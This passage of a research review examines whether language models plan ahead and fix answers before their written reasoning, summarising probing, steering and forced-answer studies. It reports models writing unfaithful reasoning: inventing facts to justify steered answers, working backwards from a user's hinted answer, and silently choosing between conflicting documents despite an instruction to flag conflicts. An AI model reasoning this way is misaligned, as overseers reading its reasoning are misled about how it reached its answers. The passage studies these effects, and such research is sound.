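If the model closes the bracket instead of writing a comma, it also has nowhere to put a "1", so the "1" will almost certainly disappear. A feature that meant "sort by something unusual" could therefore pass the test if it also promoted "1". An experimenter could replace the features for "1" with those for "2". If the model still wrote the comma but sorted by the third value, this would be much better evidence that the features represent the index it plans to use.

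Another of the paper's examples has a more serious problem. The model is asked for a function to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. It normally uses the correct formula, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. When the researchers suppressed features for the "2", it instead added 1 to the previous tetrahedral number, which gives 5 for a five-layer pyramid when the answer is 35. But the procedure traced the plan to use the formula back to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". The model hasn't read the word "tetrahedral" at that point, so the hidden state there can't contain such a plan. The suppression may have disrupted the later computation in some other way, and the procedure would still have labelled the effect planning.

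### Planned, improvised or unclear

Nainani and colleagues could label only 24 of the 60 problems, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Some of the other cases met the formal test but remained unclear. In one, the model had to write "for" later in the line, but "for" was already in the prompt, so the features might have been responding to the earlier word. In another, suppressing the features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks, which may mean that the suppression removed a plan or just that it disrupted the model more generally.

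They report that Gemma 2 2B switches between planning and improvising even from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it does each. The published examples illustrate this only in part, because they show planned and unclear tokens within the same program but no improvised ones. In the tetrahedral program, for instance, the procedure labels the opening bracket of the formula as planned, but does not label "else", a line earlier, as either planned or improvised.

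The researchers also gave the 24 labelled problems to the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been in the planned group only about 1 percent of the time. The planned problems may have been harder, though, and the instruction-tuned model's perfect score does not rule this out because the researchers had selected problems it could solve.

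Some of the base model's failures seem to come from bad plans rather than a lack of planning. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign feature made it write the correct formula. Another problem was to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The instruction-tuned model prepared to sort the digits, whereas the base model prepared to look for a maximum. Suppressing "sort" in the instruction-tuned model produced a similar mistake, a program that returns 3 instead of 321 for the digits 1, 2 and 3.

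Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The Qwen3 results fit the claim that tuning doesn't create this ability. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to training, since the sentences that test the choice of article resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of maths.

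### Separate habits or a general planner?

Hanna and Ameisen argue that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, rather than learning a general mechanism that they use wherever planning helps. Planning is hard to learn because the network must anticipate a word and work out what should come before it, and the second step differs from task to task. Models will therefore learn to plan first where planning prevents many errors. Articles are common, so a 14-billion-parameter model can learn to prepare for them while still writing most lines of verse without planning the ending.

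Their Chinese experiment shows how the second step can vary. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one is correct. The researchers took ten sentences that called for different measure words and swapped the planned-noun features between them. The measure word changed to match in up to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally did better. But features for specific measure words, the counterparts of those for "an", were often missing. About half of the effect remained when the researchers blocked indirect effects, so the noun seems to promote some measure words directly.

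The findings on Gemma 2 2B also support the piecemeal view, since the model appears to plan parts of some programs but improvises its couplets. Maar and colleagues' claim that implicit planning is universal need not conflict with this view, because every model could learn to prepare for rhymes without a mechanism that also works for verbs or code.

The evidence does not yet establish that these are separate habits. In all the tasks, a feature for the later word activates others that prepare for it, and the tools may miss further connections. A more direct test would be to disable the parts of the network that prepare for articles and check whether the model can still prepare for verbs, measure words and rhymes.

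### How far ahead the plans reach

The best-supported plans are very short. In the article and verb tasks, the planned word comes immediately after the word that depends on it. In the Python examples, the later token comes two to about a dozen tokens after the one the model is writing, but the evidence that the model planned for it is weaker.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, report predictions that extend much further ahead. They trained probes on the hidden states of two models as the models worked through software problems, reading files, editing code and running tests. The probes predicted somewhat better than chance whether the program would pass its tests 25 steps later, where a step is a whole agent action rather than a token. For one model, the probe ranked a program that would pass above one that would fail about 55 percent of the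 time on one benchmark and 65 percent on the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The probes may be detecting how hard the problem is. The agents also edited their programs only twice in a typical run of 52 steps, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the agent uses this information.

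## Is the answer chosen before the reasoning is written?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. An agent asked to fix a program might write that the bug is probably in the date parser and that it will start there. But the model may have chosen to start there before it wrote anything, in which case the reasoning would justify the choice rather than produce it. Several groups have looked for such choices in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning begins.

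### How a written plan differs from a latent one

Later positions can use a written plan in more layers than a plan held only in the model's activations. Writing also lets the model do more steps in sequence. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can build on it in the next pass. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that writing out steps extends what these networks can compute beyond TC⁰, a class of problems that certain fixed-depth circuits can solve. Garcia notes that the proof doesn't show that any particular model uses this extra capacity.

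People can also read and edit a written plan, but it may not determine the answer. Garcia gave models finished solutions to school maths problems and introduced mistakes into the last third of the steps. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B by 76 percentage points when the solution included the line that stated the answer. When he first removed that line, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the answer from that line.

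He also gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models with about 7 billion parameters, but a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1 percent of the time. These tests show how models use a solution they are given, which may differ from how they use reasoning they are still writing.

### Yes or no, before the first step

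Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a probe can read a model's final answer from its hidden states before the model starts reasoning, and whether changing those states along the probe's direction changes the answer. They also tested the hypothesis that, after such a change, the model will either invent facts to support the new answer or write reasoning that doesn't support it at all.

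The experiments used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of yes-or-no question. In Anachronisms, the model decides whether a sentence mixes up historical periods, for example by having a soldier at Iwo Jima speak into an iPhone. In the other tasks, it decides whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, or whether a statement follows from clues about the order of some objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at the colon.

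The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher "yes" score to a question the model goes on to answer "yes" than to one it answers "no", so guessing would give 0.5. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that pointed to the opposite answer.

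| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answer changed: reasoning removed | Answer changed: reasoning altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning helped least. Logical deduction also had the lowest AUC in the other four models, at 0.69 to 0.78.

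Cox and colleagues treat removing the reasoning as a direct test of whether the model formed its answer beforehand. But a model could give the same answer without its reasoning because it works the answer out from the question when it reaches the answer line. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model didn't need the reasoning. The results on the sports questions are hard to explain on either view, because the probe could predict Gemma's answers well, yet removing the reasoning changed about half of them. Perhaps the ellipsis confused the model, since it got 77.8 percent right when the prompt just asked for an answer.

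To test the second hypothesis, the researchers steered the model at every token after the prompt, using the difference between the average hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers. This vector flipped answers more often than a random vector of the same length at right angles to it. Large random vectors also flipped many answers, but the rate levelled off near 50 percent, as expected if the model were guessing.

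The changed reasoning included both predicted patterns. In one case, a steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player and drew a conclusion that followed from this. In another, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that steering can't simply have broken the model, because inventing a suitable false fact takes intact reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses, the judge, GPT-5-mini, classified 47 as the first pattern, 40 as the second, and 108 as having wrong facts and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Broken reasoning therefore seems to account for many of the flipped answers.

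In the limes example, the steering was still on when the model wrote its answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it could have pushed the answer towards "no" at the last moment. The example therefore doesn't establish that the answer was fixed independently of the reasoning. They also tried GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probe did worse on every task except Anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any answers, even on Anachronisms. They suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

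### Deciding whether to use a tool

Results were stronger for two other reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether these models would call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply in words, using requests from two datasets, When2Call and BFCL. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and dataset, and above 0.95 in three.

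Much of this may come from the prompt, because some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the BFCL requests either match the available tool or clearly don't. As with reply length, the probes need to be compared with a classifier given only the prompt's text.

The researchers then steered the models with a vector calculated from their hidden states before the reasoning. The next table shows how often this changed the decision at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

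| Model and requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. Vectors with similar activation norms from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to this direction.

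When a user asked Qwen3 to "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered and unsteered responses, and their classifications matched for 58 of the tool calls that steering added for Qwen3 on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

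This looks like rationalisation, but the experiment makes it hard for the model to do anything else. If no tool suits the request, any argument for calling one must contain a bad step. When steering prevented a tool call, the same model mostly hesitated at length, and on When2Call there were no cases that the judges agreed were invention. Knowing which response was steered, and in which direction, may also have influenced the judges.

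Steering was more effective when Qwen3 reasoned first. On When2Call, steering added a tool call in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. If the model had already decided and the reasoning only justified that decision, reasoning should make little difference. The researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so steering could alter the reasoning at many points, and the altered reasoning may then have changed the decision.

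### Walking to the car wash

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no recommendation in 6. Nine of the ten correct answers came when the model could reason in writing first, but even then it usually got the question wrong. In one response, it wrote about the weather and the effort involved, briefly raised the possibility that the car might already be parked near the car wash, and moved on.

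Jo read the hidden states with an *activation oracle*, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states inserted into it. He first tried it on states from the words of the recommendation itself, where it should have been easy to tell that the model was recommending walking. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when he asked what answer the model was going to give, 7 when he asked what it was recommending, and 11 when he asked whether it would say walk or drive, even though the hidden states were identical each time. If the oracle fails to find a decision, the reason may therefore be only that the question was badly worded.

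With the third wording, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses when it read the hidden states just before a recommendation to walk, compared with 4 of 23 cases for hidden states from unrelated texts. This is some evidence that the model was leaning towards walking before it said so, but by then it had often written a good deal of reasoning. The evidence is weakest at the start of the response, which is the only position where it would support the paper's title. There the oracle answered "walk" for 6 of the 16, which isn't clearly above the rate for unrelated texts (p is about 0.15 in Jo's one-sided test).

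The oracle also answered "walk" just before 5 of 6 recommendations to drive. If it had been detecting a decision, it should have answered "drive". It may have been detecting a default that the model had already overridden or was about to override. Jo's similar explanation is that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late in the process.

### Working backwards from a hint

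Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an answer before it wrote its reasoning, whereas researchers in the studies so far had to infer that an answer came first. In the prompt, a user asked Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is the value that makes the final answer 4.

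The researchers traced the 0.8 to features for the 4 in the hint and for the coming multiplication by 5, which activated features for dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the reasoning ended at the new answer each time. They also gave Haiku a problem it could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. Haiku answered correctly whatever the hint, though with some second-guessing.

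The cosine example has the structure of backward planning, because a representation of the final answer causes the text that leads up to it. But the user chose the answer and it stayed in the prompt, so Haiku could have looked back at the hint only when it needed a value for the cosine, without having settled on 4 before it began to write. The method doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they knew what they were looking for.

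In other models, the effect of a suggested answer may be harder to locate. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes patching hidden states at the question and at filler tokens in the response, where the suggestion seemed to influence the model. The patching recovered only 16 percent of the suggestion's effect in Gemma-4-E4B and 19 percent in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

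### Silently choosing between two documents

A model can also take its answer from one of two sources without mentioning that they disagree. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small models a question and two contradictory documents. One document might give 1922 as the year Ireland became independent, and the other 1985. In a separate test, they told a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to point out any conflict, and it did so in only 35.3 percent of 1,500 responses.

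A single direction in Qwen's hidden states showed which document it was using, with an AUC of 0.994. Without steering, Qwen used the second document in 51.5 percent of cases. Steering one way along this direction raised that to 74.7 percent and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2 percent, while a random vector had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 responses, compared with 2 for a random vector.

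"Hidden" here means that the model doesn't tell the user about the choice. The results don't show that it chose early. The direction was clearest at the answer tokens and much weaker at the end of the prompt. Predictions of whether Qwen would mention the conflict were most accurate before the response began, but their AUC was only 0.77. The strongest steering made Qwen mention the conflict in 46 of the 109 cases where it had ignored the instruction to do so.

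### Decodable early, decided early?

A probe that succeeds at the answer tokens may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with invented puzzles in which a model discusses several candidates before settling on one. Qwen3.5 4B solved 98.7 percent of them with written reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt predicted its answer no better than chance. They also trained two probes at the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The probe for that candidate was right 96.6 percent of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing.

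On multiple-choice exam questions, the same group found the opposite. While Qwen3 8B was reasoning, probes predicted its final answer much better than they predicted the option it would mention next, even before it had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it was predicting the answer the model would give rather than the correct one. This is fairly good evidence that something like an answer can exist before it appears in the text, although the model had already begun reasoning.

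Another explanation is that probes detect how hard the question is. This explanation mainly applies to studies that predict whether an answer will be correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.787 for predicting success from the first step of the reasoning. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that few such studies control for difficulty, which probes can also read from hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), features of the question predicted success about as well as hidden states did, though hidden states still helped to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Difficulty poorly explains the results on yes-or-no questions, because a hard question can have either answer.

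A default leaning is a better explanation there. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "impossible", from which the answer usually follows, rather than a state that means "my answer is no". A model could represent an iPhone at Iwo Jima as out of place without having chosen an answer.

Jo's repeated samples help to distinguish an answer that is only likely from one that is already fixed before the model writes. With no system prompt and no written thinking, Qwen3 recommended walking in 17 of 20 responses to the same question. The hidden states at the end of the prompt were identical each time, so, as with the silently chosen fruit, they can't have settled an answer that varied. They made walking likely, but the final answer also depended on which words were sampled. Most probing experiments don't collect enough responses per question to make this distinction.

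Steering with a vector that stays on throughout the response can't show whether the model had already decided, because the vector might create a decision that the model would never have made. The midpoint test proposed earlier for quadratic equations would work better. The experimenter would move only the hidden states at the end of the prompt to the midpoint between "yes" and "no", then let the model write without further steering. If the model had already decided, this should change some of its answers or make them less consistent. If it still worked out the same answers, the original states probably didn't determine them.

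### Where written reasoning changes the answer

Reasoning makes the most difference on problems with several steps that depend on each other. Gemma 2 9B improved by 24 points on logical deduction, so at least 24 percent of its answers must have changed. In Han and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 4B rose from 58 to 85 percent on harder puzzles of the same type, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18 percent, which is about chance, to 51 percent on the invented puzzles. Garcia found signs of early commitment in fewer than 5 percent of school maths problems. On these tasks, the models mostly seem to work out the answer by writing out the reasoning.

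Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on social acceptability, and it rarely corrected wrong answers to the car-wash question. In both cases, a model can reach an answer in one pass, right or wrong, and is then unlikely to work through the steps that might change it.

Reasoning may still affect the answer even when the answer can be predicted early. On Anachronisms, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 75 to 87 percent and lowered the 1.5B version's from 78 to 67 percent. Each model must have answered at least a tenth of the questions differently with reasoning than without it, although the different prompts could explain part of this. Yet the probes predicted the models' answers after reasoning almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.000 and 0.988. The state before the reasoning may therefore predict the answer that the reasoning will lead to, even when the model would have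 answered differently without it.

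## Do early choices change as the model reasons?

Even when a probe can predict a model's answer before the reasoning begins, the model may favour other answers along the way. Researchers test this by interrupting the reasoning at many points and making the model answer at each one, which shows how often its preference changes and where it settles. It is harder to tell whether a change is a *revision*, in which the model switches because of a reason to prefer another answer, or *drift*, in which the probabilities move without such a reason.

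### Interrupting the reasoning

Researchers let the model finish its reasoning, then cut the text off after the first sentence. They add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the probability of each answer. They repeat this with the cut after the second sentence, the third and so on. The *commitment point* is the place after which the most probable answer no longer changes.

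In this invented example, a model has to choose between a bus and a cab to the airport.

| Latest sentence of reasoning | Bus | Cab |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 55% | 45% |
| 1. The bus is much cheaper. | 65% | 35% |
| 2. But it's rush hour, and the bus could get stuck. | 40% | 60% |
| 3. The bus has its own lane, though. | 60% | 40% |
| 4. It takes 40 minutes, and the flight leaves in four hours. | 95% | 5% |
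| 5. I checked the fares again, and the bus is still cheaper. | 96% | 4% |

The preference switches to the cab after sentence 2 and back to the bus after sentence 3, where it stays, so sentence 3 is the commitment point. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead uses the first point at which the model would answer correctly. If the bus is the right answer, that is sentence 1, before the switch to the cab. If commitment were defined by the largest rise in confidence, it would be at sentence 4. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separates the question of whether the model can already give the right answer from the question of whether its answer then stays right.

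Tracking only the preferred answer misses smaller changes in probability, such as the rise from 55 to 65 percent after sentence 1. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probabilities of all the answers. In 16 open models, how these probabilities changed before the final answer varied between models, tasks, and questions within the same task.

Whichever definition researchers use, they can identify a commitment point only after the reasoning ends, because the model's preference might change before then. A forced answer also shows the answer the model would give if it had to stop, which may not be a choice it has already made.

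### A verdict on the last line

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured a model's preference at every token before its answer. They gave Qwen3 4B four numbers and asked whether the sum was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

Let $\xi$ be the model's state after the text so far, and let $y$ be a possible answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The score of that answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it next:

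$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

The preference is the difference between the two scores:

$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

Suppose that at some point "Verdict: yes" has a probability of 8 percent and "Verdict: no" has 1 percent. Then $\delta = \log 8 \approx 2.08$, and "yes" has 89 percent of the probability that the two answers share. The researchers count the model as committed from the first token at which $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that this answer stays more probable than the other until the verdict.

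By this measure, the preference settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of the task, and 31 tokens before it in a task comparing two sums. A few early cases raise these averages, and the medians for the first three versions were only 9 or 10 tokens. In a stricter repeat of the experiment, the averages fell to 3.5 to 4.7 tokens for the even-or-odd tasks and 13.7 for the comparison.

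Part of this lead is unsurprising, because the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, and anyone who has read that line also knows the answer. A lead of a few tokens is therefore weak evidence of a choice that exists only inside the network.

Before the commitment point in the even-or-odd tasks, the model's preference changed sides between 2.4 and 6.6 times on average. The researchers also tried predicting the verdict from the first preference that was strong and had not just changed sides. This rule usually picked a preference from the very start of the response, and it was right only 51 or 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A model can therefore strongly favour one verdict over the other without having settled on it. At the start of the response, the model was about to write the first partial sum, so $\delta$ compared two continuations that it was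 very unlikely to produce.

The same rule was right 95 percent of the time in the comparison task, perhaps because the larger sum is often obvious from the numbers. In eight of the model's ten mistakes on this task, its preference settled on the wrong answer before it gave the verdict, by an average of 19 tokens.

### A sudden jump in confidence

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied longer reasoning about maths, logic and science problems. The researchers tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B, measuring each model's confidence in its preferred answer after every sentence. On one set of maths problems, GPT-OSS's largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times its second largest. The model usually went from having no clear answer to having its final one in a single sentence, which the researchers call the *commitment boundary*.

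Where this boundary fell depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 percent. Both then kept writing, often rechecking an answer that no longer changed.

To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning about competition maths problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other, they kept all of the reasoning and altered numbers only after the boundary.

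| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept: altered before the boundary | Answer kept: altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. But heavily altering the text after the boundary still changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, so the model still uses what it writes there. The later steps might also be useful as checks. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, even if it would have caught one.

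The researchers made a jump in confidence more likely by keeping only runs in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident in the right answer with it. In a maths problem, the jump may also come at the sentence that completes the calculation. The model would then have found the answer at that point, rather than chosen between answers it already had.

Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to detect the boundary and stop the reasoning there. The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that this cuts the reasoning by up to 55 percent with negligible loss. On maths problems, the method cut Gemma's reasoning by 55 percent, but the probe missed the boundary in a quarter of runs. On the same problems, GPT-OSS kept 98 percent of its full accuracy and used 26 percent fewer tokens with a cautious setting. With the fastest setting, it kept 89 percent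 and used 39 percent fewer tokens. On logic puzzles, its accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent, and it used only 6 percent fewer tokens.

### Choosing a move in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found more switching when GPT-OSS 20B navigated a maze, shown as text, to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each.

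The model's preferred move switched 6.0 times on average before it settled, at a median of 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. Only 37.0 percent of decisions settled before the model first mentioned a move it might make. But among the 753 decisions with a clear written conclusion, all but one settled before the model wrote that conclusion, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

The researchers describe a gradual process rather than a sudden jump. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 35 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92 percent in the last quarter. The chance of a switch between one measurement and the next fell from 13.3 to 1.9 percent. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 90 percent, the preference later switched again in 8.9 percent of cases.

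Averaging could make sudden jumps look gradual, because decisions that jump at different points have an average that rises slowly, but it can't produce six switches in a typical decision. The difference probably has more to do with the tasks, because both groups tested GPT-OSS 20B. The answer to a maths problem may be unavailable until the model has done the calculation, whereas in the maze the model has four moves to choose from at the outset and can compare them repeatedly.

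### A leaning or a settled choice?

Most of the evidence that models choose before they reason comes from other kinds of tasks. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted the same models on four tasks. The table shows their results for Qwen3 4B. A switch is lasting if the new answer holds for several sentences in a row.

| Task | Preferred answer never changed | Switches per example | Lasting switches per example |
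|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Maths problems with short answers | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

According to the abstract, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, but that average depends on the mix of tasks, which included twice as many tool choices as maths problems. The model usually changed its preference on maths problems but nearly always kept the tool it favoured before reasoning. The tool result fits the earlier finding that probes can predict whether Qwen3 4B will call a tool at all.

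Difficulty has a similar effect in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general knowledge questions, answers forced early in the reasoning often matched the final answer. On graduate-level science questions, forced answers started close to chance and improved as the model reasoned.

Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem that a model could solve without reasoning. Early probes tend to do best on problems of that kind, such as the anachronism questions. The two sets of findings mostly describe different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to.

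The number of possible answers also matters, because a probe can often succeed by detecting a leaning when there are only two or four. In the maze, the prompt made GPT-OSS lean towards moving right. Before any reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of 66 percent in decisions that ended with a move to the right, but only 14 percent in those that ended with a move up or down. A probe could predict many of the moves to the right from this leaning, even though the model chose other moves from similar prompts. A general leaning is less useful for predicting answers to maths problems, which have many more possible answers.

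Models can also change an answer they strongly lean toward. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer, all five of their models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms, although those answers were easy to predict beforehand. Jacopin says Gemma 2 2B never corrects an early commitment to a rhyme, but that claim is about the layers of a single forward pass, not changes over the course of a text.

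### Revision or drift?

Datta and colleagues treat a switch as noise if the model soon returns to its previous answer. In the airport example, their smoothing would remove the one-sentence switch to the cab, even though that sentence gave a good reason to prefer the cab and the next one answered it. Since a lasting switch can also happen without any reason, the length of a switch doesn't show whether it is revision or drift.

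In the maze, the model's preference for a move depended heavily on the written reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the move that matched the reasoning had an average probability of 60 to 67 percent, while the move the model had originally made from that prompt had only 13 to 17 percent. Steering the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a particular move worked no better than adding a random vector.

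A single added sentence could change which move the model preferred. The researchers inserted a sentence, written as if the model were double-checking its work, claiming that its second choice was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 70 percent, the preference always switched to the suggested move. When the probability was 95 percent or higher, the preference still switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

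This shows that added text can change the model's preference, but not that reasons can, because the added sentence only asserts that another move is correct. The researchers also forced an answer immediately, so the model had no chance to check the claim and reject it. An experimenter could test for revision by comparing this sentence with a true observation that favours the same move and with a false one, letting the model continue reasoning after each.

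For 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model at successive points in its reasoning whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move switched 682 times, but only 14 of those switches came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. The switches therefore rarely came from correcting a mistake about these facts. They could still have come from working out a better route, which the questions didn't cover.

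The quality of the moves is better evidence of drift. The preference switched from a poor move to one of the best available 182 times, and from one of the best to a poor one 161 times. If most switches were well-founded revisions, the moves should have improved more than this. But a model can also revise a choice because of bad reasoning, so the near balance doesn't show that the switches happened for no reason.

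Abandoned answers to maths problems seem less random. Scalena and colleagues compared separate attempts by GPT-OSS at the same problem and looked at the wrong answers it held with some confidence before reaching its final answer. For a typical pair of attempts, 71 percent of the distinct wrong answers appeared in both. Random drift would be unlikely to produce so much overlap. But some of these answers may be intermediate results. If a model calculating 12 × 3 + 5 has to answer just after writing that 12 × 3 is 36, it may say "36", and replacing this with 41 would not be revising a plan.

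*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes changes of answer in models that reason through repeated hidden computation instead of written text. In 32 percent of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then ended on another that it had also favoured for at least three. In 72 percent of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent by chance. The new answer was correct in 52 percent of reversals. The paper's interpretation, that the model rejects a superficial match in favour of the right answer, is plausible, but a model that usually starts with the most similar option would also tend to abandon it if its preference merely drifted. The 52 percent figure is better support, since switching at random between four options would lead to the correct one at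 most a third of the time.

### Backtracking in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check", but counting such phrases is a risky way to measure revision. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), "wait" accounted for 87 percent of the matches to a list of phrases that suggest a reversal. The researchers hadn't compared the list with human judgements, and they say that it doesn't count real revisions.

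The meaning of "wait" may depend on where it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses before and after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the model is typically exploring alternatives, and afterwards it is typically checking or restating a solution. Scalena and colleagues also found that hedging was common after the commitment boundary, where the answer hardly ever changed.

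Boppana and colleagues compared backtracking with changes in the answer that a probe predicted. They had another language model mark places where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered something or reached a sudden realisation. These places appeared mostly in responses where the predicted answer also shifted substantially, but the results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same point. Backtracking therefore seems to indicate that the answer was uncertain at some stage, but it doesn't reliably show when the preference changed.

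Backtracking can also accompany wrong answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3 8B at 60 competition maths problems. A single early correction was often compatible with a right answer, while wrong attempts contained more bursts of backtracking near the end. These bursts may not cause the mistakes, since a hard problem could produce both. Other mistakes involve no late revision. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8 percent of its errors, it had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and kept it to the end.

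### Does it take more to change a settled choice?

If a model's choice of the bus is as stable as Bratman expects an intention to be, it should be harder to switch the model to the cab than it would have been to make it choose the cab in the first place.

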